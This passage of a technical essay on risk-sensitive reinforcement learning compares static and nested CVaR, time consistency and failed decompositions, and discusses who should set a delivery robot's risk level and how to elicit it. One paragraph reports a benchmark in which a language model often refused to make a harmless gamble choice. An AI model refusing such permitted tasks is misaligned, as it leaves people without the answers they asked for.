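where each ρ uses the probabilities that hold in the state the agent has reached by then. The agent starts at the last step, gives every state a value, and treats those values as the outcomes of a gamble one step earlier.

This makes the evaluations consistent. A state's value depends only on what can still happen from there, and because ρ is monotone, raising that value can never lower the value of an earlier state. Coache and colleagues cite Andrzej Ruszczyński's 2010 theorem that, conversely, every time-consistent measure has this nested form under mild conditions.

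Ties are a small exception. Nested CVaR gives no weight to states above its cut-off, so a plan with a poor action in such a state can be optimal at the start, but not once the agent reaches that state. Moghimi and Ku point out that giving the mean some weight at each step removes the problem, since every state then affects the objective.

Applying CVaR at every step keeps decisions consistent over time, but the resulting number is hard to explain. An owner can look up the average over the worst tenth of days in her records, but not a CVaR of CVaRs of CVaRs. The nested number also depends on how finely the engineer divides time. A robot that makes ten decisions a second applies the measure ten times as often as one that makes one, so changing the control rate can change how cautious it is even if alpha stays the same. Gagne and Dayan added more chance steps after state B and found that nested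 CVaR at 0.1 preferred a sure loss of 4 to an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures anyway, and leave open whether the conflict between consistency and interpretability can be avoided. A 2009 theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer, which Moghimi and Ku cite, answers much of that question. Among law-invariant convex measures, only the entropic ones give the same value whether the agent applies them once or step by step. With γ = 1, the entropic value of the loss that needs two failures is -0.017 under either span. If the designer also requires positive homogeneity, which makes the measure coherent, only the mean and the worst case are left, so a designer who wants CVaR has to choose a span.

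### Optimising a static measure

An agent that maximises the mean needs to know only its current state, because past rewards are the same whatever it does next. Under static CVaR, past rewards matter because they help determine whether the episode ends in the bad tail. Once the designer fixes the threshold η in the first section's formula for CVaR, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which the total return falls below η. Standard methods can do this if the state includes s, the reward collected so far. For the rest of the episode, the agent tries to collect at least η - s. An outer search finds the best η. Moghimi and Ku credit this reduction to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott (2011).

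Suppose the delivery robot has an unavoidable 10% chance of a morning puncture, which subtracts 500 from the day's total. In the afternoon it chooses between the short route, which returns 83.6 on average, and the slow one, which always returns 80. For static CVaR at 0.1 of the day's total, the best threshold is -400.

- After a puncture, s is -500, so the robot needs 100 to reach the threshold. No outcome on either route exceeds 100, so minimising the shortfall is the same as maximising the mean, and the robot takes the short route.
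- Without a puncture, the robot is safe as long as it loses no more than 400. The slow route guarantees that and the short route does not, so the robot takes the slow one.

The resulting CVaR is -416.4, compared with -420 for a robot that always takes the slow route. Under nested CVaR at 0.1, the short route has a value of -64 every afternoon, so the robot would always take the slow route.

For other spectral measures, Moghimi and Ku use one threshold for each CVaR in the mixture. With discounting, the agent also has to track how much later rewards have been discounted. Their algorithm fixes the thresholds, trains a policy, resets the thresholds to the quantiles of that policy's return, and repeats. They prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching the best policy. For CVaR alone, an exhaustive search over the single threshold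 finds the optimum, but a similar search over many thresholds would take too much computation.

### How the effective risk level moves

The robot with a static objective behaves as if its alpha were 1 after a puncture and close to 0 otherwise. Its stated level is still 0.1, but the worst tenth of all days consists entirely of puncture days. In general, the effective level in a state is the fraction of that state's possible futures that belong to the original tail:

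alpha now = probability that s + the remaining return ≤ the alpha-quantile of the whole episode's return

If several outcomes fall exactly at the quantile, only part of their probability counts. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) writes the same thing as a recursion in which the next level is the current level times the factor by which the adversary multiplies the next state's probability. These factors average 1 when weighted by the original probabilities, so the next levels average to the current level under the same weights. In the puncture example, this average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

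Moghimi and Ku work through an example that uses the mixture 0.7 CVaR(0.4) + 0.3 CVaR(0.8). The process moves to one of two states and then ends with one of three returns.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total returns | 5 (50%), 8 (30%), 9 (20%) | 6 (40%), 7 (30%), 10 (30%) |
| CVaR(0.4) becomes | CVaR(0.5) | CVaR(0.25) |
| CVaR(0.8) becomes | CVaR(0.86) | CVaR(0.7) |
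| New weights | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.625 and 0.375 |
| Value of the new mixture | 5.36 | 6.16 |
| Probability after reweighting | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The worst 40% of all episodes consists of every return of 5, with probability 0.30, and returns of 6 with a probability of 0.10. All the 5s are in state 1, where they make up half of the outcomes, so CVaR(0.4) becomes CVaR(0.5) there. The 0.10 is in state 2, where it makes up a quarter of the outcomes, so CVaR(0.4) becomes CVaR(0.25). For the worst 80%, the same calculation gives 0.52/0.6 ≈ 0.87 in state 1, slightly above the paper's 0.86, and 0.28/0.4 = 0.7 in state 2. Within each state, the weights then shift towards the component in whose tail that state is overrepresented. Averaging the two states' values with the reweighted probabilities gives 5.59, the same as the original mixture's value at the start.

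The agent is less risk-averse in state 1, the worse state. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* describes the opposite case, in which the agent becomes more cautious after good luck, and notes that this may seem unintuitive.

Cash in hand alone does not determine the agent's risk level, however. Moghimi and Ku follow an agent trained on CVaR(0.5) through ten steps of simulated trading. Its level starts at 0.5, falls to 0.083, climbs to 0.819 and ends at 0. The level is 0.083 when the agent's accumulated loss is largest, at 0.97, because the agent has spent the money on an asset that has since risen in price and is about to sell it at a profit. A level near 0 also does not always mean that the agent is trying to avoid the worst case. If no available action could bring the total below the threshold, the agent is indifferent between all of them.

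An agent whose level moves in this way sticks to its plan. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the level rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent arrives in B. At that level the gamble is worth 0.7, so the agent takes it. Frédéric Godin showed in 2016 that, under technical conditions, a static CVaR objective is time-consistent with respect to a CVaR whose level varies over time, though *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that working out the sequence of levels isn't easy. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a given policy and, if no other policy is uniformly better, constructs step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent.

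These results weaken the argument that static objectives are irrational. They also make consistency a weak guide to choosing an objective, because so many policies are consistent under some sequence of measures. The designer still has to decide whether that sequence is desirable, since it could, for example, make a robot ignore the risk of crashing once it has a puncture.

### Applying a fixed measure at every step

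Many programs instead take the learned distribution of the remaining return at each step, compute its CVaR at the original alpha, and pick the action with the highest value. Like a static measure, this method uses the full distribution of the remaining return, but like a nested one, it keeps alpha fixed. A modified version of Gagne and Dayan's example shows why the resulting policy can be optimal for neither measure. The agent can now decline to start and receive a sure -0.5. If it starts and lands in B, it chooses between a cautious option (-1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0) and a bold one (-2 with probability 0.1, otherwise 1).

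| Method, at alpha = 0.1 | Start? | Option in B | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | yes | bold | 0.7 | -2 |
| Nested | no | none | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Fixed level at every step | yes | cautious | -0.1 | -1 |

The fixed-level agent chooses the cautious option in B because it evaluates only the worst tenth of outcomes there. At the start, it faces only a 1% chance of losing 1, so it accepts. Its policy is worse than the static agent's under the static measure and worse than the nested agent's under the nested measure.

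The loss can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues have an agent choose twice between a sure -5 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and -10 with probability 0.1. If the agent applies CVaR at a fixed level of 0.1 at every step, it takes the sure loss both times and ends with a total of -10. Gambling twice has a static CVaR of 79 (the paper's table prints 7.9, which leaves out the division by 0.1). Zhou and colleagues also prove that for measures other than the mean, repeating this kind of update need not converge to the optimal risk-adjusted value.

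### The flaw in earlier CVaR decompositions

Because the effective level determines how a static agent should act, researchers built algorithms that make the level part of the state, find the best action for every state and level, and work backwards. They claimed that these algorithms were optimal. Moghimi and Ku report that *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that such decompositions cannot be relied on to find good policies, and that the optimality claims in papers by Chow and colleagues (2015) and by Stanko and Macek (2019) are inaccurate.

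A small example shows how such a procedure can fail. With probability 0.5, an episode returns 10. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a coin flip for -10 or 20. At alpha = 0.5, both choices have a static CVaR of 0, because the worst half of episodes all return 0 with the sure 0 and return -10 or 10 equally often with the coin flip.

For each way the adversary could divide the level between the two branches, the procedure uses whichever choice is better at the resulting level. The coin flip is better at levels above 0.75 and the sure 0 is better below. The lowest value the adversary can reach is then 2.5, with a level of 0.75 at the choice and 0.25 in the other branch. But no policy is worth 2.5, because a real agent makes one choice and the adversary picks the worst level for that choice, which is a level of 1 against the sure 0 and 0.5 against the coin flip. An agent that trusted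 the procedure would turn down a sure return of 1 for a policy worth 0.

The error comes from optimising the policy separately for each level. The decomposition is exact for a fixed policy, so Moghimi and Ku use it only to explain how a trained agent's risk preference changes.

### What speaks for each span

A static measure fits tasks that have a natural end and in which early gains can make up for later losses, such as a trading day with a fixed budget. The designer can state the objective in terms of whole episodes and check it by counting them. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2025) consider it a main drawback that the resulting plan is a precommitment, which the agent may later no longer want to follow. This problem is serious for people, who can change their minds, but less so for a program that takes the running total as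 an input and was trained to follow the plan. It returns if an operator restarts the agent halfway or a second planner takes over from the current state, because the record of past rewards is lost and the risk level resets to alpha.

A static measure of total loss treats losses to different people as if they offset one another, which they don't, and keeping better track of past losses doesn't fix this. In the puncture example, it may be reasonable to accept more risk on a day that is already bad if a crash would only cost the owner money, but the morning's puncture is no reason to drive less carefully when a crash could injure a pedestrian.

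Nested measures avoid this, and they suit tasks that have no clear end or in which someone reassesses the risk at every stage, as in much of finance. They require more work from the designer, who has to choose alpha for a given step length and should test it on a chain of failures like the one at the start of this section before trusting it. Training can also take a lot of computation. Earlier methods simulated extra transitions from every state the agent visited, although the method of Coache and colleagues needs only complete episodes.

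A designer can also measure risk over a span between a single step and a whole episode. Applying CVaR at 0.1 to each trip and averaging over trips would send the robot down the slow route with or without a puncture, and the resulting number would still be easy to explain. But this would not prevent a run of moderately bad trips from adding up to a ruinous week.

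## Deciding who sets the risk level

So far "the designer" has been one person who chooses the risk level and bears the consequences. But a real delivery robot has a developer who trains it, a delivery company that deploys it, a customer who uses it, pedestrians who share the pavement with it, and a regulator who may have to approve it. Each can have good reasons for wanting a different alpha.

If nobody sets an agent's risk level, the agent still ends up with some attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured this in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) by offering language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 was indifferent when the sure amount was 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the paper counts as perfect risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and adjusted more to the type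 of decision, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. The tests used only even odds, so they are weak evidence about how these models treat a 1% chance of a crash. Still, a company that replaces one model with another may change its agents' attitude to risk without anyone deciding to.

### What each candidate knows and stands to lose

The developer sees how the agent fails across all its users, including any fault that every copy shares, but knows much less about how badly a failure harms a particular customer. In the OpenAI-funded report *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that reckless agents expose developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. The developer's losses can differ from its users' losses. A developer worried about its reputation may set alpha too low, because crashes make the news and slow deliveries do not.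 If its terms of service leave customers to pay for crashes, it may set alpha too high.

The deploying organisation knows the local stakes and the alternatives, including the return from the slow route. It may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe how a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised. They think a disclaimer would probably have protected the airline legally but reduced customers' trust somewhat. A deploying organisation that can pass on its losses with a disclaimer has less reason to choose a cautious agent.

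Users know best how much loss they can bear, but one user's attitudes to risk may conflict. An investor can be cautious both about short-term losses and about having enough money at retirement, and no single portfolio satisfies both. Clatterbuck and colleagues also point out that some attitudes are unacceptable whoever holds them. For example, a self-driving car should not be calibrated to an owner who likes to drive 30 mph over the speed limit.

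The user may also bear only part of the harm. Suppose the short route's crash still costs 1000 in total, but the robot's owner pays 100 and an injured passer-by bears the other 900:

| Who is counting | Normal trip | Delay | Crash | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | The slow route pays | Choice at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who pays for everything | 100 | 40 | -1000 | 83.6 | 67.2 | 80 | slow |
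| Owner who pays 100 | 100 | 40 | -100 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 80 | short |
| Passer-by | 0 | 0 | -900 | -9 | -18 | 0 | slow |

An owner with an alpha of 0.5 takes the slow route if she pays for the whole crash and the short one if she pays a tenth of it. Asking her to be more careful is a poor remedy, because when she pays only a tenth, she would need an alpha below 0.37 to switch to the slow route. It is better to include the passer-by's loss in the return before debating alpha.

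Letting the passer-by choose has the opposite problem. He gains nothing from a faster delivery, so he prefers the slow route at every alpha unless someone pays him. A risk-neutral passer-by would accept the short route for 9 per trip, which the owner can afford because that route earns her 12.6 more on average. At an alpha of 0.5 he would want 18, which is more than she gains, so they would not reach a deal. Passers-by are also hard to consult, since nobody knows in advance whom the robot will hit.

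A regulator can collect accident reports from every company and hold them all to one rule, so that a careful developer does not lose customers to a reckless one. But its incentives are skewed, because the public blames it far more for accidents it allowed than for useful services it prevented, while the companies it oversees press it to be lenient. A single alpha for all delivery robots would also set the same risk level for an empty warehouse and the street outside a school.

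Whether the user's attitude to risk should prevail depends partly on why it matters to her. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her savings and happens to win. Although she is richer, the adviser has deprived her of something if she minds having risks taken with her savings, but not if her caution was only a strategy for ending up with money.

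They connect the two views to two kinds of product. A proxy agent acts in the user's name, for example by writing emails, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool only has to deliver good results, so its developer can fix the attitude in advance or offer a menu, as pension providers do. The broker Charles Schwab offers one such menu, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. The conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10% with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A developer could publish similar records for travel assistants, such as how often each version missed a flight and how long its users waited in airports.

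### One trip and a million trips

Suppose a million customers each send the robot out once, and the trips are independent. The total return of the short route then has a mean of 83.6 million. Its standard deviation is only about 0.11 million, because a single trip has a standard deviation of about 110 and the total's grows with the square root of the number of trips. The slow route earns exactly 80 million, more than thirty standard deviations below the short route's mean.

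| | One trip | A million independent trips | A million trips with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the short route | 83.6 | 83.6 million | 83.6 million |
| Standard deviation | 110 | 0.11 million | 110 million |
| CVaR at 0.01 | -1000 | 83.3 million | -1 billion |
| Slow route | 80 | 80 million | 80 million |
| Choice at 0.01 | slow | short | slow |

A customer and a developer can agree on CVaR at 0.01 and still want different routes, because the customer applies it to one trip and the developer applies it to the total across all trips.

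The developer's favourable total includes about 10,000 crashes. The developer can settle the disagreement by paying every customer 80 regardless of the outcome, but only if crashes cause purely financial losses and can't kill anyone. The customers are then exactly as well off as on the slow route, and the developer keeps about 3.6 million. The dispute is then over compensation instead of alpha, which is usually easier to resolve.

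A delivery company that makes 100 trips a year can rely much less on losses averaging out. On a single trip, the short route does worse than the slow one 10% of the time. Over 100 trips, the short route earns less in total about 27% of the time, because two crashes are enough to erase its advantage. The risk becomes negligible only over thousands of trips.

The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if failures are perfectly correlated, for example because a faulty update reaches every robot at once. The developer then faces a 1% chance of losing a billion, and the large number of trips gives no protection.

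Much weaker correlation can also change the decision. Suppose a shared fault could make every trip end in a crash, while other crashes are independent and just rare enough to keep each trip's overall crash probability at 1%. At an alpha of 0.01, a fault probability of about 3 in 100,000 is enough to make the developer prefer the slow route. The fault doesn't change any one customer's odds, so only someone responsible for the whole fleet has a reason to react to it. A developer may therefore need to be more cautious than many of its customers.

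### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf an artificial agent decides when it bears no moral responsibility of its own. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could be a proxy for "low-level" agents, the people (such as drivers) who would otherwise have made each decision. It could also be a proxy for "high-level" agents, such as developers and regulators, who control many decisions at once.

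In Thoma's first example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and she finds that neither irrational nor immoral. Across 100 independent cases, always choosing the second option saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people whom the certain rescues would save. She argues that, viewed across all these cases, insisting on the certain rescue is unreasonably cautious.

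Thoma's second example is a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a collision that kills two people in another car. She thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Across 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes kills about 200, with only a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

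She offers no survey of what people would do in these cases, and the two supposedly human choices imply very different risk levels. If the return is the number of lives saved, CVaR favours the certain rescue at every alpha below 0.75. If the cost is the number of lives lost, it favours staying in lane only when alpha is below 0.002. A developer who wants one level to reproduce both choices would have to set alpha below 0.002, and an agent that cautious would come close to judging every other decision by its worst case.

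One reply to the problem is that users would agree to a common setting, since everyone gains if cars coordinate, for instance to prevent traffic jams. Thoma accepts this where one car's results depend on what the others do, but in her two examples they don't. A common setting there changes the choice each agent makes without improving the odds it faces, so a risk-averse user has no reason to agree to it.

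Another reply is that developers and users share responsibility, so the agent can represent both. Thoma answers that somebody still has to decide whether to judge the agent's choices one at a time or across thousands of cases, because the two approaches lead to different programs. She also thinks sharing the blame would be unfair. Developers would have to answer for extra deaths that result from respecting users' caution, and users would have to answer for decisions that make sense only across a whole fleet.

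She leaves open whether users or developers should set the risk level. In favour of users, she points out that reasonable people disagree about risk, and that a developer who imposes one attitude on everyone overrides them. But she also points out that developers decide for thousands of cases at once and cannot easily ignore the total. The argument from disagreement is strongest for risks that users take with their own money or safety. It is weak in the lane example, because the car's passenger is safe either way and it is hard to see why his attitude to risk should decide which strangers are in danger.

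The people at risk have a better claim, and in these examples they would side with the developer. Suppose someone knows she will be one of the four people the rescue team could save, but not which one. Her chance of survival is 25% if the centre always chooses the first accident and 37.5% if it always chooses the second. She will either live or die, so she wants the higher chance of living whatever her attitude to risk. Similarly, someone equally likely to be the pedestrian or either person in the other car has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and about 0.07% if it changes lanes.

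This argument supports the risk-neutral program and doesn't depend on adding up lives over thousands of cases, but it assumes that the people at risk are equally likely to be in each position. Often they aren't, since people who never drive are always the pedestrian. A policy that saves more lives overall can still put most of the danger on one group.

### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

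A developer usually has to set an agent's risk level before knowing anything about the user. Lara Buchak argued in 2017 that someone choosing for another person without knowing their attitude to risk should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Thoma cites this principle, as do Clatterbuck and colleagues, who report that Buchak also applies it to choices made for several people at once.

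If the reasonable range for the delivery robot's customers runs from an alpha of 0.1 to 1, the principle gives 0.1 and the robot takes the slow route. Customers who would have accepted the risk then lose 3.6 per trip on average. That loss seems acceptable to avoid risking a customer's money, at least until she has had a chance to state her preference.

The principle needs a lower limit on what counts as "reasonable", because without one it leads to the worst-case measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it is an open question what sets the limits. Under this principle, whoever sets the lower limit in effect chooses the default alpha.

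The principle also gives different answers depending on what the agent applies it to. A very cautious rescue centre chooses the certain rescue if it considers the number of lives saved in one dispatch, but the second accident if it considers the prospects of each potential victim, who does not know which accident she will be in. A developer who adopts Buchak's rule has to specify which of these the agent evaluates, and for harm to people, each individual's prospects seem the better choice.

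The decision can be divided among the candidates, since none is well placed to make all of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven degrees of developer control, from an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk completely to one with a single fixed risk profile. An agent near the user's end of the list follows her attitude except where it is unreasonable. For the delivery robot, a regulator could limit the danger to passers-by, the developer could set a cautious default and take charge of shared faults, and the customer could adjust the level for losses she pays herself. Liu and colleagues, who doubt that one level suits all applications and users, have built a language model whose risk level can be adjusted after training.

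### How institutions have settled the number

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that has to decide how large a deposit to demand from a robot's owner. A risk-neutral agency would demand the expected cost, and a very conservative one would demand the worst possible cost. For the short route, an agency using CVaR would demand 376 at an alpha of 0.025, but nothing at an alpha above about 0.16.

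The axioms restrict the agency's choice of formula but don't determine the risk level. Majumdar and Pavone say only that the measure will depend on the agency's attitude to risk and perhaps on the application. They use the agency mainly as a teaching device, although they can imagine a real one and describe the need for drone rules as already pressing.

Bank regulators set the level for expected shortfall at 97.5%, or CVaR at 0.025 in terms of returns. The old rules used VaR at 99%, or 0.01. The Basel Committee chose the new level largely for continuity. It wanted to capture about as much risk as before while getting more stable results from banks' models, and it did not derive the level from how often society is willing to see a bank fail. If losses follow a normal distribution, the old measure lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean and the new one 2.34, so the change hardly affects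 the amount of capital.

The two levels no longer match when returns are far from normal. On the short route, the old rule would require a deposit of 1000, and the new one 376. If the crash probability fell from 1% to 0.9%, the old rule would require no deposit, while the new one would still require about 334. The new measure is more stable, as the Committee intended, but for this robot it can be much less strict. Critics also object that expected shortfall is harder to check against past results, and the Basel rules still use VaR for that purpose.

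A designer should not copy the 2.5% from banking into an agent's objective. In banking, it makes a risky position more expensive without ruling it out, because a bank that wants to keep the position can hold more capital. Similarly, the robot's owner could borrow the deposit of 376 at 5% interest, pay about 19 a year, and keep using the short route, which earns her an extra 3,600 on average over a thousand trips. But if the 2.5% is the alpha in the agent's own objective, the robot never takes the short route.

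Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management for high-risk AI systems, requires that the residual risk, meaning what remains after safety measures, be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The provider, usually the developer, runs the risk-management process and must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act does not set their values. One provider could accept the short route at an alpha of 0.9 and another could reject it at 0.5 without contradicting any figure in the Act.

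## Turning a stated tolerance into a number

The person who sets an agent's risk level seldom has a value of alpha in mind. A robot's owner may know that she would give up some income to avoid a crash, that her firm could not survive a certain loss, or that she wants fewer than one crash in a thousand trips. A designer can turn this knowledge into a parameter by asking her to choose between gambles, inferring her attitude from her behaviour, working back from a loss she must not exceed, or training agents at several risk levels and letting her compare the results.

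### Asking for choices between gambles

*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses a standard question, the choice between a gamble with two outcomes and a sure amount. The designer might offer the owner either a sure 45 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The designer then raises the sure amount if she takes the gamble and lowers it if she doesn't. If each answer halves the remaining range, five answers narrow a range of 0 to 90 to less than 3. The sure amount at which she is indifferent is her certainty equivalent, and an objective that represents her attitude has to give the gamble that value.

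Suppose she settles on 75. The return of 0 makes up the worst tenth of outcomes, so a distortion function g values the gamble at 100 · (1 - g(0.1)). Setting this equal to 75 gives g(0.1) = 0.25, so the worst tenth gets a quarter of the weight. CVaR, dual power and the Wang transform each have exactly one setting that fits:

| Measure | Condition | Setting | Multiplier for an event of probability 1 in 10,000 | Value of policy A |
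|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.1/α = 0.25 | α = 0.4 | 2.5 | 59.0 |
| Dual power | 1 - 0.9^ν = 0.25 | ν = 2.73 | 2.7 | 56.8 |
| Wang | Φ(-1.28 + λ) = 0.25 | λ = 0.61 | 9.3 | 40.5 |

Her answer sets the parameter within each family but does not determine which family to use. All three agents prefer the slow route when it yields 80. If it yielded only 50, the first two would take the short route, while the Wang agent would still take the slow one.

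Other coherent measures that fit her answer differ much more. Because g is concave, they all multiply the rare event's probability by at least 2.5, so CVaR is at the lower limit. The measure at the upper limit puts one sixth of its weight on the worst case and the rest on the mean. It also values the gamble at 5/6 × 90 = 75, but it multiplies the rare event's probability by about 1,667. We can therefore infer very little about a 0.01% risk from an answer about a 10% risk.

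### A second question that separates the families

The next table shows how an owner with each of these four measures would answer two further questions.

| Question | CVaR, α = 0.4 | Dual power, ν = 2.73 | Wang, λ = 0.61 | One sixth on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a 90% chance of 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Value of an even chance of 100 | 0 | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| Most she would pay to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000 | 25 | 27 | 93 | 16,675 |

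The coin flip is easy to picture and separates all four. An owner who would pay more than zero for it cannot be using CVaR at 0.4, because that measure averages only the worst 40% of outcomes, all of which return 0.

But the coin flip identifies the right family only if that family is on the designer's list. Suppose the answers are 75 and 27, as the Wang transform predicts. A mixture with weights of 0.13 on CVaR at 0.1, 0.33 on CVaR at 0.5 and 0.54 on the mean gives the same two answers, but multiplies the rare event's probability by only 2.5. If rare disasters matter, the designer has to ask about one, as in the last row. An answer near 93 would support the Wang transform, and one near 26 would support either CVaR or dual power, which give nearly the same answer to that question.

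Small errors in the answers also matter. If the owner hesitates between 70 and 80 for the first gamble, alpha could range from 0.33 to 0.5, and Wang's multiplier for the rare event from about 5 to 15.

The designer can avoid committing to a family by asking more questions. Under a mixture of CVaRs, the value of a gamble is a weighted sum of its CVaRs, so each answer becomes a linear inequality on the weights. *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness* (2022) uses such inequalities to build the set of mixtures consistent with the answers. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) builds a similar set for a model based on prospect theory, then uses the worst measure in it. Using the worst measure is safe after many answers but extreme after few. Under the most pessimistic coherent distortion measure consistent with the single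 answer of 75, policy A has a value of -97, so the robot would stay in the depot if the short route were the only one.

Wrong answers are the usual problem with this procedure. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that every answer is correct, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true preference. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) accepts that answers may be inconsistent and includes versions of its method that allow for errors.

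*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each candidate measure a probability and updates it after every choice. With a simulated person who chose correctly only 60% of the time, the method could roughly identify the right measure after about 100 choices. In another simulation, the true preference combined CVaR at 0.2 and 0.1 with VaR at 0.2 and was not among the candidates. The method still assigned certainty to a candidate with 0.3 in place of 0.2, which meant only that this candidate fitted better than the others on the list.

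An answer of 75 may reflect how the owner values money rather than how she weights probabilities. Someone who doesn't distort probabilities and has a utility of x^0.366 for a return of x would give the same answer. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* cites a method by Abdellaoui that separates utility from probability weighting. The first step finds a series of amounts that are equally spaced in utility, using the same probabilities throughout so that their weights cancel. For each amount in between the lowest and highest, the second step finds the probability at which a gamble between those two is worth that amount, which reveals the weights. If the amounts from the first step are far from equally spaced in money, no distortion measure will represent her well.

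### Whether the answers hold across framing and stakes

A 90% chance of 100 is the same gamble as having 100 and facing a 10% chance of losing it. An owner who values the first at 75 should therefore pay up to 25 to insure against the loss in the second. If she would pay only 15, her first answer implies an alpha of 0.4 and her second implies 0.67. Asking both versions is a quick way to check whether her alpha depends on how the question is worded.

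People often fail such checks. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, an imagined disease threatened 600 people. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, only 22% chose the certain one. Every concave distortion measure except the mean ranks the certain option higher in both versions, so none can reproduce both majorities. Gagne and Dayan also cite a finding that people take more risk after a loss only if the loss is unrealised, for example because they still hold the asset.

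Charles Holt and Susan Laury reported in 2002 that people became more cautious when real payoffs were at least twenty times larger, but not when the larger payoffs were hypothetical. A designer's questions are usually hypothetical, so the answers may understate how cautious the owner would be with real money.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin that shows a problem with extrapolating from small stakes. If a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility always turns down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, however rich she is, she must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount. An agent using the entropic measure with γ = 0.001 turns down both bets, however large the gain in the second. An agent using CVaR at 0.9 also turns down the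 small bet, but accepts the large one once the gain exceeds 1,250.

CVaR extrapolates more sensibly here, but it assumes caution doesn't grow with the stakes, which Holt and Laury's results contradict. It is safer to ask about amounts close to those the agent will handle.

### Inferring the measure from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective that would explain observed actions. Most versions assume that people care only about the average outcome. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) allows for any coherent measure that a finite list of linear constraints can describe. The designer needs a record of situations and actions, and a model of what each action could have led to.

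The method estimates the set M of probability models behind the person's risk measure. It starts with every possible model, which amounts to the worst-case measure, and each observed action rules some out. For example, if a driver stays close to a car that might brake, her set is unlikely to contain models in which braking is almost certain. With little data, the estimate therefore errs towards caution. In a simulated test with three possible disturbances, about 20 observations brought the estimate close to the true set.

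Ten participants then used a joystick to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the leading car made one of five moves at random, and a sharp slowdown had a probability of 0.025. Participants knew the moves but not the probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. Some drivers dropped back before each move, and others stayed close throughout.

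The coherent model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers, with up to about 30% less error. But for one driver the error doubled from 5.6 to 11.6, because the estimated set still contained almost every possible model. Because of this driver, the average error across all ten is only slightly lower for the coherent model (5.85) than for the risk-neutral one (5.96). Majumdar and colleagues also warn that the method would still label a driver as cautious if they became risk-neutral halfway through, since it cannot restore models it has ruled out.

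Singh and colleagues extended this work with a maximum-likelihood method, which allows for drivers' mistakes by treating better actions as more probable rather than certain. Ten participants drove a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The method's error in following distance was lower than a risk-neutral model's for all ten, by about 11% on average and 22% at most. The most cautious driver discussed in detail acted as if the leading car would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the actual probability was 0.3. CVaR can raise 0.3 to 0.85 only if alpha is about 0.35 or less. But the leading car braked every five seconds on average, so this alpha doesn't show how the driver would treat an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

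Gagne and Dayan also used maximum likelihood to estimate each player's alpha. In their model,

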